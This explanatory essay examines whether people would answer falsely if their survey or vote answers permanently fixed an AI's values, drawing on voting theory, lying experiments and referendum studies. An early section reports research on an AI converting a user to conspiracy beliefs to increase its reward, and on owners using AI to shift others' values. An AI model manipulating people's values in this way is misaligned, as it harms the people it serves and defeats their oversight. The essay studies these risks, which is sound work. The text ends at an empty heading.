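# Strategic misreporting when people's answers will fix an AI's values permanently

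## Freezing an AI's values, and why people might answer falsely

Strategic misreporting is the practice of giving a false answer to a survey, a vote or another count of opinion in order to get a better outcome. Voters do this when they abandon a favourite who has no chance and vote for the less bad of two front runners. The same behaviour could distort attempts to tell artificial intelligence (AI) systems what people value. Companies that build these systems already ask members of the public how the systems should behave, and they keep revising the rules they write. Some proposals would go much further and *freeze* the values of powerful AI, which means recording what people value at one date and binding the AI to that record with no later revision. The purpose is to prevent anyone from later changing what the AI serves by changing what people want.

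People who contributed to such a record would know that it was final, and some would see a reason to skew it. It is an open question how much stronger that reason becomes when the result is permanent, and which ways of collecting and combining answers hold up when people exaggerate, vote in organised blocs or otherwise answer falsely.

### The case for a freeze

Human values change, and AI systems can change them. An AI trained to satisfy people can do well by giving them what they want or by making them want something easier to supply. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this danger with a small model. An AI can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes them at first and scores the first exposure at −100. That exposure makes him a believer, and he scores each later one at +100. Suppose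 the AI's task is to maximise the sum of these scores, each based on Bob's values at the time. Three exposures total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and each further exposure adds another 100. The AI's best policy is to convert Bob and keep him converted, even though he would have refused before his values changed.

Freezing Bob's values removes this incentive. Let R₀ be the way Bob scores events at the start, R₁ the way he scores them one step later, and so on. The AI just described uses R₀ for the first step, R₁ for the second, and so on. Under what Carroll and colleagues call the initial-reward objective, it uses R₀ at every step. Bob's enthusiasm after his conversion then gives the AI no reward, and its best policy is to leave him alone.

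Manipulation could also come from other people. In a world with many AI systems, owners would have reason to use theirs to shift everyone else's values in a direction that suits them. Attack looks easier than defence because an attacker can check whether the target has taken up the new value, while a defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful information, and no reliable test for that exists. These systems could not influence a record of people's values made before they became powerful.

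The protection is only partial. If Bob already believed conspiracy theories on the recording date, an AI bound to his values of that date would keep showing them to him and would draw him back if he stopped believing them. Carroll and colleagues add a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, yet he would hate the life once he had it. An AI serving his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however miserable he becomes, because it counts only the earlier Derek's scores. So a freeze can give an AI an incentive to influence people, and it can preserve bad values as well as good ones. It would also preserve ignorance, since opinions recorded in the 2020s about uploading minds or redesigning the human genome would come from people with no experience of either.

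Objections to fixing an AI's values permanently predate current AI systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, complained that designers who wanted to give an AI a few great moral principles never asked what would happen if they had picked the wrong ones. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he proposed that an AI should instead start from what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and that this starting point should be replaceable. He warned that permanent rules would have to be right on the first attempt. One of his design aims was to avoid creating "a motive for modern-day humans to fight over the initial dynamic", meaning the procedure the AI starts with.

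A freeze creates that motive because the recording date becomes the last chance to influence what the AI will serve. People could put the effort they might have spent manipulating one another afterwards into answering strategically instead. The model with Bob leaves this out because it takes his initial scores as known. In practice, somebody has to ask him and several billion others, then combine their answers.

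### Whether a frozen record could last

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that values could be fixed almost literally for good. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. With AGI, they argue, people could build institutions that pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

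They first argue that writing preserves values badly, because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about a technology invented last year. An AGI that had spent a long time discussing a set of values with the people who held them could keep judging new cases, and engineers can copy it without loss. The probability that random damage corrupts a majority of the copies falls exponentially with their number, and spreading them across the planet guards against disasters such as earthquakes.

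Even if an AI's values are stored perfectly, a system that keeps learning might drift from them, much as people do. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system whenever a hard decision comes up, tell it only what it needs to know, and ask for a ruling. It could also brief several copies in different ways and take a majority vote. A very cautious institution could go further and halt any inquiry that might unsettle its values, even philosophy or technological progress as a whole.

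The remaining threat is outside interference, but the argument assumes an institution that already has uncontested economic and military power, for instance because most of the world's powers agreed to set it up. Such an institution could watch for rivals and stop them from arming. Natural disasters large enough to threaten it are rare, and an AI civilisation with energy sources that don't depend on sunlight could survive most of them.

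Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman regard the arguments about storage and outside interference as solid. They are less certain about alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the intended goal, and about drift, though they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. They are most confident about a span of millions of years on Earth, because even a completely stagnant civilisation could last that long. Over trillions of years, they think contact with aliens is the most likely disruption. They also allow that institutions that keep doing philosophy might all end up behaving similarly whatever values they started with, in which case the values recorded at the start would matter much less.

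The philosopher William MacAskill restated the argument in more practical terms in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He imagines a dominant power that wants to fix a constitution indefinitely. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, gives the AGI the means to do so, stores copies in several places, and periodically reloads the original to check that its successors have not strayed. He compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. Two countries could similarly bind themselves to a treaty, so the method does not require a single world power.

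These arguments are about whether a freeze is feasible, not whether anyone will attempt one. The step about alignment is the weakest, because methods for aligning AI remain imperfect and a freeze enforced by a misaligned AI would preserve something other than the record. Lock-in is also a broader idea than a freeze. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman see some merit in institutions that resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. A strict freeze would block those too. Whether the freeze would last a million years or fail after fifty hardly affects the honesty of the answers, because people who believe the record will last have a reason to skew it.

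### Reports and mechanisms

In economics and voting theory, a *report* is what a person says or votes, which may differ from what that person prefers. *Misreporting* is giving a report that differs from one's true preference in order to get a better outcome. Honest mistakes and changes of mind do not count as misreporting.

*Exaggeration* is misreporting that overstates how strong or extreme one's preference is. Suppose a survey asks how frank an AI should be about medical risks. A respondent exaggerates if they would mildly like more frankness but answer that anything short of full disclosure is intolerable. In *bloc voting*, a group agrees to submit the same reports to gain more influence than its members would have separately. A congregation, a political party, or a few thousand strangers with a shared website could do this.

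A *mechanism* is a rule that turns everyone's reports into an outcome. Examples include counting first choices, averaging scores, and training an AI on the answers by a fixed procedure. A mechanism is *strategyproof* if no single person can gain by misreporting, whatever others report. This is a demanding standard, since one exception among billions of possible combinations of reports breaks it. Majority voting between two options meets the standard, because voting for the option a voter likes less can only help that option win.

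### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The situation is different with three or more options. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved, in 1973 and 1975, that a voting rule must be either a dictatorship or manipulable if it lets every voter submit any ranking of the options and picks exactly one winner without using chance. The theorem requires that each of at least three options can win under some combination of ballots.

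A rule is a dictatorship if there is one voter whose favourite among the possible winners always wins, regardless of the other ballots. A rule is manipulable, or not strategyproof, if for at least one combination of true rankings, some voter can get a winner they truly prefer by submitting a false ranking while everyone else's ballot stays the same.

An election with nine voters illustrates manipulation. Under plurality rule, each voter's first choice gets one vote and the option with the most votes wins. In this election, ties go to A.

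| Number of voters | True ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A > B > C |
| 4 | B > A > C |
| 1 | C > B > A |

If everyone votes honestly, A and B get four votes each, C gets one, and A, the ninth voter's last choice, wins the tie. If she votes for B, her second choice, instead of C, B wins five to four. She is *pivotal*, which means that her report changes the outcome given everyone else's reports. Her false vote also leaves the tally with no first-choice support for C, which would mislead anyone who later consulted it to learn what these nine people valued.

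No cleverer rule can avoid this, as a case with two voters, Ana and Ben, shows. Under a strategyproof rule, Ben's menu is the set of winners he can still bring about by varying his ranking once Ana has submitted hers. The rule must give Ben his favourite item on the menu, since otherwise he would misreport to get it. A short argument shows that the menu always includes Ana's top choice and depends on nothing else in her ranking. Suppose that her top choice is x, and that Ben's menu contains x and y but not z. If Ana ranks x first, z second and y third, and Ben ranks z first and y second, Ben gets y. Had Ana falsely ranked z first, z would have been on the menu, Ben would have taken it, and Ana would have done better. So under a strategyproof rule, Ben's menu must contain either Ana's top choice alone or every possible winner. Similar reasoning excludes a rule that switches between the two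 depending on Ana's top choice. Ana is therefore a dictator if Ben's menu is always her top choice alone, and Ben is a dictator if it always contains every possible winner. Induction extends the result to any number of voters. The argument requires a third possible winner, so it doesn't apply to majority voting between two.

Changing the form of the ballot does not help. Gibbard's own result covers any deterministic procedure with at least three possible outcomes, including those in which people score the options or tick every one they approve of instead of ranking them. Unless one person can dictate the result, somebody's best report will sometimes depend on what others report. A record of human values detailed enough to guide an AI could take far more than three forms, so the theorem applies to any deterministic mechanism for producing one, unless the mechanism limits the preferences people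 may hold or express. The theorem does not cover mechanisms that involve chance, such as drawing one person by lot and adopting that person's choice.

The theorem guarantees that somebody can gain by manipulation under at least one combination of rankings, but that combination might almost never occur. If the example had five voters who rank A > B > C instead of four, honest voting would give A five votes, B four and C one. If the supporter of C then switched to B, the resulting tie would go to A, and she would gain nothing. The theorem also doesn't show how much a manipulator gains, because rankings don't record the strength of preferences. A voter who narrowly prefers B to A can submit the same ranking as one who would give up a year's income to avoid A. The effect of permanence depends on both the frequency and the size of these gains, because a gain that lasts forever is worth more than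 the same gain for a year.

Strategyproofness concerns one person acting alone, so groups need separate treatment. Suppose five voters rank A > B > C, four rank B > A > C, and two rank C > B > A. If everyone votes for their first choice, A wins. If one of C's two supporters switches to B, A and B tie at five votes each, and the tie goes to A. If both switch, B wins with six. The two can change the result only by switching together, and an agreement to do so is the smallest possible case of bloc voting.

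### Current practice

Companies that write values for AI today can easily revise them. OpenAI, for example, publishes the Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed five to twenty prompts, chosen because reasonable people might disagree about the best reply. They ranked four possible responses to each prompt and explained their rankings. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses by applying the Model Spec, and compared the two sets of rankings.

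On average, participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI notes that the ranking model had earlier been trained on data that included human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec, so some of the agreement may come from that training.

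The participants' rankings did not decide anything directly. Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which staff weighed against safety policy, product changes already under way and risks the data could not reveal, such as mass manipulation. Staff adopted some proposals, deferred some and set others aside. A participant who wanted to tilt the outcome would have been one of about a thousand people ranking responses that somebody else had selected, and staff would still have reviewed the results. OpenAI does not list strategic answering among the limitations, and there may have been little of it because participants had so little to gain. The exercise is therefore weak evidence about how people would behave if their rankings were binding and final.

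OpenAI and Anthropic both revise the documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) calls the Spec "an evolving document". Any employee may propose a change, a group drawn from several departments approves updates, and the text usually aims to describe behaviour no more than about three months ahead. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the constitution it uses to train its Claude models, which had been a list of standalone principles, with one that explains why Claude should act in certain ways. Someone who dislikes part of either document can hope to change the next version.

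Nobody has yet run a permanent elicitation, in which the values collected from people would bind an AI with no later revision, so there are no data on how people answer one. The evidence comes from analogous cases in which people had something to gain from a false answer: elections and referendums, contracts that the parties may or may not be able to reopen, an award that an organised bloc captured, and the comparisons of AI outputs that companies use to train their models. None of these outcomes was permanent in the way a freeze would be, so applying this evidence to frozen values always requires inference.

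## A three-option vote held every year or once and for all

In the nine-voter example, the lone supporter of C could make B win instead of A by voting for B, her second choice. She knew how the other eight would vote. A voter usually has to guess how others will vote, but she can still estimate whether she would gain more than she loses by voting falsely.

Let p be the probability that she is pivotal between A and B, and let Δu be the amount by which she prefers a year under B to a year under A. Let c be the utility she loses by giving one false answer, for example because dishonesty makes her uncomfortable. The *horizon factor*, D, is the number that multiplies one year's gain when the outcome lasts forever. If she values each year at a fraction δ of the year before, D = 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).

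In a yearly vote, a false answer affects one year, so misreporting is worthwhile if pΔu > c. In a frozen vote, it affects every later year too, so misreporting is worthwhile if pΔuD > c. Suppose p = 0.05, Δu = 0.4, c = 0.1 and δ = 0.95, so D = 20. The expected gain in a yearly vote is 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02, a fifth of c, so she votes honestly. In a frozen vote, it is 0.02 × 20 = 0.4, four times c, so she votes for B.

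She breaks even at a horizon factor of D = 5, which an outcome lasting six years would exceed. A freeze that failed after fifty years would have a factor of about 18.5, so she would be almost as tempted to misreport as if it were permanent. Her patience matters more. For a permanent outcome, the horizon factor is 5 at δ = 0.8 and 100 at δ = 0.99.

A freeze lets her influence all the later years with a single false answer. It does not make B more valuable to her in total. If she misreported in every yearly vote, her expected gains would also add up to 0.4 in present terms, but she would bear the personal loss from misreporting each time, for a total of 2.

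### When a false vote backfires

So far, a vote for B could only help her or make no difference. But if C is more popular than she thinks, which it might be, her vote for B could also hurt her. Suppose a year under C is worth 1 to her, a year under B 0.4 and a year under A nothing. If there is a 0.04 probability that her switch from C to B makes B win instead of C, she risks losing 0.6 a year. Her expected gain is now (0.05 × 0.4) − (0.04 × 0.6) = −0.004 a year, even before she counts the personal downside of misreporting. Freezing the result multiplies this loss by 20, to 0.08. She should vote honestly in both cases, but she has more reason to when the result is frozen.

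The same holds for any voting rule. Let g be the expected yearly gain from a false report, after allowing for backfiring. A freeze changes this gain to gD. Since D is positive, permanence multiplies the incentive but does not reverse its sign. If g is zero or negative, misreporting brings no expected gain however long the freeze lasts. If g is positive, a large enough D will outweigh any drawback of misreporting that does not grow with D. Under a strategyproof mechanism g is never positive, so the mechanism remains strategyproof when its result is permanent. An approximately strategyproof mechanism offers less protection because it only keeps the possible gain small, and a freeze multiplies that gain.

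This result assumes that the yearly gain stays constant and that no vote affects later ones. In a real series of votes, honest support for C might encourage others to back C the following year. A vote held once and for all removes that reason for honesty, so some voters who would have stayed with C might switch.

A false vote can also backfire when too many people cast the same one. *Is It Ever Safe to Vote Strategically?* (Slinko and White, 2008) gives an example with 23 voters, who each name a first choice before a run-off between the two leading options.

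| Number of voters | True ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A > B > C |
| 6 | A > C > B |
| 7 | B > A > C |
| 6 | C > B > A |

If everyone is honest, A gets ten votes in the first round, B seven and C six. C drops out, and B beats A by 13 to 10. If two of the four voters who rank A > B > C vote for C in the first round, B drops out instead, and A, their first choice, beats C by 17 to 6. If all four do this, A drops out and C, their last choice, beats B by 12 to 11.

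Slinko and White call this *overshooting*. *Undershooting* is the opposite problem, in which too few like-minded voters join in. In one of their examples, 41 voters award points to five options according to rank. If two to six voters from a group of ten misreport in the same way, their last choice wins, but if eight or more do so, their second choice wins. A strategic vote is *unsafe* if it could leave the voter worse off than an honest vote would, depending on how many people with the same preferences also cast it, and *safe* if it might help and carries no such risk.

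The false vote for B in the nine-voter example is safe in this sense because honest voting elects A, the voter's last choice. In the earlier calculation, she risked throwing away a win for C because she was unsure of the other voters' preferences. Slinko and White instead assume that voters know everyone's true preferences and are unsure only about who will vote strategically.

Unsafe votes would be more dangerous under a freeze. In a yearly vote, four people who overshot would live with C for a year and correct the mistake at the next vote. In a frozen vote they could not correct it, so they would gain more from agreeing beforehand who should switch, provided that organising did not take too much effort.

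The danger does not deter misreporting in every vote, however. Slinko and White extend the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem by proving that every voting rule it shows to be manipulable can sometimes be manipulated safely.

### Guessing how others will vote

With the numbers above and no risk of backfiring, misreporting is worthwhile only if p exceeds 0.25 in a yearly vote, or 0.0125 in a vote held once and for all. In a large population, p can fall below even the lower threshold.

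Suppose that each of n other voters picks A or B by tossing a fair coin. The lone voter is pivotal only if the others tie exactly, and the chance of that is about √(2/(πn)). It falls below 0.25 with about ten other voters and below 0.0125 with about 4,000. Because the chance is proportional to 1/√n, a horizon factor of 20 makes misreporting worthwhile in an electorate 400 times as large. With eight billion voters, the chance is about 1 in 110,000, and the expected gain from misreporting in a frozen vote is about 0.00007, far below the loss of 0.1. If one option is even slightly more popular, the chance is practically zero.

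Someone who votes out of concern for others might decide differently. Suppose she believes that B would benefit each of the eight billion people by 0.0004 a year, a thousandth of what it is worth to her. In the coin-toss case, the expected benefit of her false vote is then about 570 under a freeze. It is more than 28 even in a yearly vote, so she would vote falsely with or without the freeze. Many people who answered questions about an AI's values would presumably care about its effects on others, and they would not always answer honestly even when p is small. They might also hope that many like-minded people would misreport too, which is the kind of incentive Slinko and White study.

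A low chance of changing the result can also encourage people to answer falsely for reasons other than winning. Slinko and White mention a barber who voted for a fringe party to show his frustration with the main ones, but said he would have been horrified if it had formed the government. People have less reason to protest this way in a frozen vote, because there is no later vote in which anyone could respond.

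Voters can also use past results to predict how others will vote. Suppose the nine people vote every year and the first count is four for A, four for B and one for C. The supporter of C now knows that C has almost no chance. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the other eight will split evenly again, her expected gain from misreporting is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, twice the 0.1 she loses by misreporting, even though the result lasts only a year. In a frozen vote, she has no earlier count to consult. If her best estimate of the chance of an even split is only p = 0.01, her expected gain is 0.01 × 8 = 0.08, which is less than 0.1, so she answers honestly.

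| Situation | Expected gain in a yearly vote | Expected gain in a frozen vote |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.05, no risk of backfiring | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| p = 0.05, with the risk of losing C | −0.004 | −0.08 |
| p = 0.01, no earlier count | 0.004 | 0.08 |
| p = 0.5, after a close count | 0.20 | 4.00 |

In each case, misreporting benefits the voter only if the figure exceeds 0.1. A frozen vote held without an earlier count could therefore attract less misreporting than a yearly vote with published results. But a pilot survey, an opinion poll or a running total could reveal a close race, and the frozen vote would then create the strongest incentive to misreport in the table. An organiser could keep interim counts secret, but could not easily stop a party or a church from polling its own members.

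A voter may also be unsure what she will want later. If she has a 10% chance each year of permanently ceasing to care whether A or B governs, her horizon factor falls from 20 to about 6.9. At 20% it falls to about 4.2, which is below the break-even point. If the 10% is instead her chance of permanently coming to prefer A by the same margin, the false vote has a negative expected value under a freeze, because it would leave her stuck with B after she had changed her mind. Here a longer horizon does reverse the sign of the expected value, since the yearly gain is no longer constant. But a voter who wants her present values to prevail whatever she later thinks would ignore this risk, and a freeze may appeal to exactly such voters.

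### Whether the cost of lying rises with the stakes

The calculation assumes that a false answer lowers her payoff by 0.1 whether the result lasts a year or forever. This penalty would have to rise fourfold before she answered honestly in the permanent vote. If it rose twentyfold, in proportion to the stakes, permanence would give her no added reason to lie. Economists have tested how the size of the stakes affects lying, but with money rather than votes.

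In the most common design, people roll a die in private and report the result, and higher reports earn more money. Researchers cannot tell whether any one person lied, but they can compare the group's reports with what fair dice would produce. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies that used this design or a similar one, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On its scale, 0 means that a group earned as much as honest people would, and 1 means that everyone reported the best-paid result. The average was 0.234, so participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

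Raising the stakes had almost no effect on how much people lied. The largest possible gain ranged from a few cents to $50, and an extra dollar changed the score by −0.005 in comparisons between studies and by +0.003 within them. If people had a fixed aversion to lying, and it was moderate for most of them, lying should have increased as the rewards grew.

Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017), in *Incentives and cheating*, suggest that a fear of exposure hides the effect. In their model, a person lies if the money exceeds a fixed dislike of lying plus a fear of getting caught, and the fear grows with the money. They tested this with two games. In the cheating game, participants rolled a die in private and won a prize if they reported a five. In the mind game, they thought of a number before rolling and won if they reported that the die had matched it. Nobody else could know this number, so nobody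 could expose a lie. Each combination of game and prize had 75 participants, and about 17% would have won if everyone had reported honestly.

| Prize | Reported a win in the cheating game | Reported a win in the mind game |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 25% | 32% |
| $5 | 29% | 47% |
| $20 | 33% | 41% |
| $50 | 23% | 49% |

The cheating game showed no significant trend. In the mind game, lying increased unevenly with the prize. The rise was clearer in a second version in which another participant lost money, from 28% at $1 to 49% at $50. Even so, at least half of the participants in the mind game turned down $50 they could have had by lying.

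Answers about values are more like the mind game, since nobody can prove that a person does not hold the view they report. Abeler and colleagues found in experiments that people over-reported less when the experimenters could find out the true result, and concluded that people want both to be honest and to look honest. A secret ballot removes much of the worry about looking dishonest. Voters may also not think of voting for their second choice as lying, because the rules allow it. Kajackaite and Gneezy describe an earlier experiment in which participants played company heads reporting their earnings and knew that a false report was legal. Lying rose from 18% to as much as 79% as it became more profitable.

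More recent findings on the effect of stakes are mixed. Le Maux, Masclet and Necker (2024), in *Monetary incentives and the contagion of unethical behavior*, found less dishonesty at their highest payments in a repeated cheating game. *On the robustness of monetary stakes and lying* (2026) reports no effect in a die-roll experiment with a broad online sample from the United Kingdom.

*Hitting Rock Bottom* (Alfonsi, Bauer and colleagues, 2026), a much larger field study, found that cheating rose sharply with the stakes. In it, 5,664 Kenyans played a version of the mind game for between 30% and 151% of average daily income. They silently chose heads or tails before a toss of five coins, then named their choice after seeing the result. When the gain from lying rose from 40 to 200 shillings, the estimated share of people who cheated rose from 42% to 71%. Hardship also increased cheating. Half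 of the sample played during the Covid-19 crisis, when median earnings had fallen by 51%. The estimated share who cheated ranged from 29% at low stakes before the crisis to 86% at high stakes during it.

The experiment with the largest stakes took place in 18 villages in Bangladesh. In *Large Stakes and Little Honesty?*, Leibbrandt, Maitra and Neelim (2017) asked one villager (the sender) to recommend one of two ways of dividing a sum of money with a stranger. Only the sender knew which division was better for the stranger. The sum was either 100 taka, about a day's income, or 10,000 taka, about six months' income for one person. At the higher stakes, a successful lie gained the sender 4,000 or 5,000 taka. Truthful recommendations fell from 66% to 47%, so nearly half of the senders stayed honest even when lying could gain them several months' income. Only 30 senders played for the large sum,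 and the falls were smaller or less certain when the researchers compared games that divided the money in the same proportions. The result still fits an aversion to lying that grows more slowly than the stakes.

In some of the games for 100 taka, senders could also say nothing. Almost a fifth did, which reduced the number of true messages but not the number of false ones. A survey that let people skip questions might similarly lose honest answers and keep false ones.

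As stakes rise, people may also care less about those a lie would hurt. In *Externalities, stakes, and lying*, Gneezy and Kajackaite (2020) paid participants according to a number from 1 to 10 that they reported. Participants knew the experimenters could check the number later. When the payment was at most €10, 30% falsely claimed the top number if nobody else lost money, but only 14% did so if another participant lost money. With payments five times larger, the shares were 22% and 17%, and participants lied about as much whether or not someone else lost money.

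High stakes can also change what people believe about others. *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues* reports an experiment in which 100 participants lied more with £5 at stake than with £0.01. They also became more suspicious of the other players, whose honesty had not changed. Alfonsi and colleagues argue that such beliefs can make cheating less psychologically uncomfortable, since lying carries less stigma when people think it is common. If people expected others to exaggerate in a frozen vote, c might therefore fall.

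On balance, these experiments suggest that when nobody can check the answers, people's aversion to lying grows more slowly than the stakes, though people differ widely. The freeze in the example multiplies the stakes by 20, and some of the experiments multiplied them by 50 or 100, but they started from very small sums. Fifty dollars is a few hours' wages in a rich country, and even the gain in Bangladesh was about three months' income. A permanent decision about what powerful AI serves could affect the rest of a person's life and the lives of their descendants. Kajackaite and Gneezy did not know what their participants would do for $500. The experiments also offered private gain, whereas some voters might see exaggeration as a duty to future generations and so could feel almost no aversion to answering falsely.

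## The ticket-stub referendum: answers when a vote may or may not bind

The lone supporter of C had a reason to vote falsely because there were three options, but she would have none in a majority vote on a single proposal. Economists have studied such votes closely because governments use surveys to estimate what people would pay for things that no shop sells, such as cleaner air. Some researchers assume that people always answer these surveys truthfully, while others expect the truth only when it serves the person answering. A field experiment at a sports-card show in 2001 compared these views by varying the chance that a vote would take effect.

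### Why a final yes-or-no vote rewards honesty

Suppose a town votes on whether to plant trees and charge every household $10. Let U₁ be a voter's utility if the town plants the trees and collects the money, and U₀ her utility if nothing changes. Let a be how much her voting yes instead of no raises the probability of planting. In a majority vote between two options, a may be tiny but is never negative. Voting yes instead of no changes her expected utility by a(U₁ − U₀).

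If she prefers the trees, this is zero or positive, so she cannot gain by voting no. If she prefers to keep her $10, it is zero or negative, so she cannot gain by voting yes. She doesn't need to guess how others will vote, because their votes affect only the size of a.

Suppose the result binds the town only with probability q. The change becomes qa(U₁ − U₀), which has the same sign for any q above zero. The same reasoning covers an advisory vote, or a survey of a random sample, as long as more yes answers make planting more likely. If q is zero, no answer serves her better than any other. Economists call a question *consequential* if the person answering cares about the outcome and thinks the answer might influence it. If a question is inconsequential, incentives can't be used to predict how people will answer it.

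A freeze raises the stakes but does not change whether she should expect to gain or lose. The economists Richard Carson, Theodore Groves and Mark Machina note in a paper in the Environmental Law Institute's *Stated Preference* (2000) that the size of the stakes generally does not change the incentives a question creates, although it can affect who takes part.

The argument also requires that the vote influences no other decision and that the town can make everybody pay. If a charity instead asks people whether they would donate towards the trees, anyone who wants trees has a reason to say yes, because that encourages the charity to start a collection that others may contribute to.

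### The vote at the sports-card show

Carson, Groves and colleagues (2004), in *Probabilistic Influence and Supplemental Benefits*, recruited visitors at a show in Tucson, Arizona. Each received $10 for turning up and voted once, in a side room. The vote was about ticket stubs from the 1996 game in which the baseball player Cal Ripken Jr. broke the world record for consecutive games played. If more than half of the people in the room voted yes, everyone paid $10 and received a stub. Otherwise nobody paid or received one. The stubs were so rare that only one of more than 400 participants had ever seen one, so people could hardly expect to buy one elsewhere.

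Under some rules, a successful vote took effect only if a ten-sided die landed on certain numbers. One group knew their vote was hypothetical. For two other groups, the die decided only whether people paid for their ticket stubs or got them free.

| What followed if the vote passed | Participants | Voted yes |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays and gets a stub | 96 | 45.8% |
| 80% chance of this, otherwise nothing | 46 | 41.3% |
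| 50% chance of this, otherwise nothing | 52 | 48.1% |
| 20% chance of this, otherwise nothing | 50 | 44.0% |
| Nothing (hypothetical vote) | 58 | 60.3% |
| Everyone gets a stub, with an 80% chance of paying and a 20% chance of getting it free | 55 | 58.2% |
| Everyone gets a stub, with a 20% chance of paying and an 80% chance of getting it free | 49 | 71.4% |

The yes shares in the first four rows do not differ significantly (p = 0.92). Across those rows, 110 of 244 people (45%) voted yes. The hypothetical vote drew significantly more support (p = 0.04). This result is hard to reconcile with the view that people always answer truthfully, since the participants voted on the same stub at the same price.

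In the last two rows, one answer influences two outcomes. Let v be the value of a stub to a participant in dollars. In an ordinary vote that binds with probability q, she gains q(v − 10) on average if it passes, so she should vote yes only if v is above 10, whatever q is. If she gets the stub free whenever she does not have to pay, she gains q(v − 10) + (1 − q)v, which equals v − 10q. She should then vote yes if v is above 8 when the chance of paying is 80%, and if v is above 2 when it is 20%. Support was 45% in the ordinary votes, 58% with an 80% chance of paying, and 71% with a 20% chance. The two rules with free stubs together drew significantly more support than the ordinary votes (p = 0.001), but the difference between those two rules is less certain (p = 0.08 in a one-sided test).

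Someone who valued the stub at $5 and voted yes under the last rule chose the better of two packages, so she was not exactly lying. But anyone who concluded from the tally that 71% of people would pay $10 for a stub would be badly wrong, and an AI bound to a record of such votes could make the same mistake. Carson and Groves (2011) point out in *Incentive and information properties of preference questions* that the experimenters had made the link between the two outcomes obvious. In an ordinary survey, people would have to notice such a link themselves.

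The evidence that the chance of binding makes no difference is weaker than the p-value of 0.92 might suggest. With 50 people voting at a 20% chance and 96 at certainty, the experiment could easily have missed a true difference of 15 percentage points. The researchers also could not observe what a stub was worth to each person, so they inferred that the binding votes were honest from the theory and from the similar yes shares. In a related paper, *Consequentiality* (2014), Carson, Groves and List extended the theory to people who do not simply maximise expected utility, and again reported experimental results consistent with it.

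The experiment varied the chance that a vote would bind, not how long its result would last. Increasing either one multiplies the gain from each answer for someone who cares only about outcomes. But raising the chance from 20% to 100% is only a fivefold increase, while a freeze could multiply a year's stakes by 20 or more. The price was also only $10, which participants had just been given.

On moral questions, a voter's answer may depend on how likely the vote is to bind. Suppose she believes it is wrong to endorse an AI that ever deceives a patient, but also that patients would be better off with one that sometimes did. Endorsing that AI troubles her conscience whether or not the vote binds, but patients benefit only if the vote binds. She might therefore vote no when the vote will probably be ignored and yes when it is sure to take effect. Chen and Schonger argue that people who weigh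 duty as well as outcomes choose differently depending on how likely their decision is to take effect. A longer-lasting result could also move her towards yes, because the outcome would matter more. It is not obvious which of her two answers an organiser should treat as her true preference.

### Rejecting an offer in hope of a better one

Even a yes-or-no vote can reward a false answer if another vote may follow. In an example from Carson and colleagues, a school district asks voters to approve new funding. If they refuse, the district must either keep its present funding or return with a smaller request. A voter who would accept the first proposal but prefer a smaller one may gain by voting no.

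Suppose she values a $100 million plan at 4, a $60 million plan at 10 and current funding at 0. Let r be the probability that the smaller plan will pass if the larger one fails. Defeat is worth 10r to her on average, so she should vote no if r is above 0.4. Her vote would look like opposition to any increase, although she wants one. People think this way about laws too. Carson and colleagues cite research on a proposed Desert Protection Act in which people expected a different version to follow if the current one failed.

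Such expectations are often reasonable. Voters in Saginaw Township, Michigan, rejected a $243 million school bond in 2023, a $169 million request in 2025 and a $94.2 million request in May 2026, according to the Mackinac Center's *Vote no means vote no* (2026), an opinion article from a group that favours lower taxes. The Wisconsin Policy Forum's *Voters approve majority of referenda even as retry efforts increase* counted 36 retries of failed questions among the 94 school referendums held in one year. In a study of local votes on land conservation, Pearson-Merkowitz found that places where a proposal narrowly failed later held about 0.5 more referendums, and passed about 0.28 more, than places where one narrowly passed. These figures don't show how many people voted no to get a better offer, since many Saginaw voters presumably disliked all three requests.

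If a no vote is as final as a yes vote, r is zero and the voter should accept the $100 million plan. Finality therefore removes this motive for misreporting, which is the clearest way permanence could make answers more honest.

However, a freeze makes only the adopted record permanent. If voters reject a draft, its sponsors could return with another. A voter who finds the first draft acceptable would then have a reason to hold out, because the next one might be better and would also last forever, so a year's wait would matter little by comparison. To remove that reason, the organisers would have to make rejection final too, and she would have to believe them. She would find that hard to believe if rejection left powerful AI systems with no agreed values, since somebody would almost certainly propose new ones.

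A single final vote also gives power to whoever writes the proposal. In *If at First You Don't Succeed*, Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal studied school budget referendums in Oregon, where a limited number of further votes could follow a defeat. Their model assumes that officials want the largest budget they can get. Such an official might start high and ask for less after each defeat if several votes were available, but could propose the $100 million plan if there were only one. A majority who felt as this voter does would honestly approve it, even though all of them would have preferred to spend $60 million. The tally would accurately show that they preferred the plan to nothing, but not what they wanted most.

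### Surveys that people expect to count

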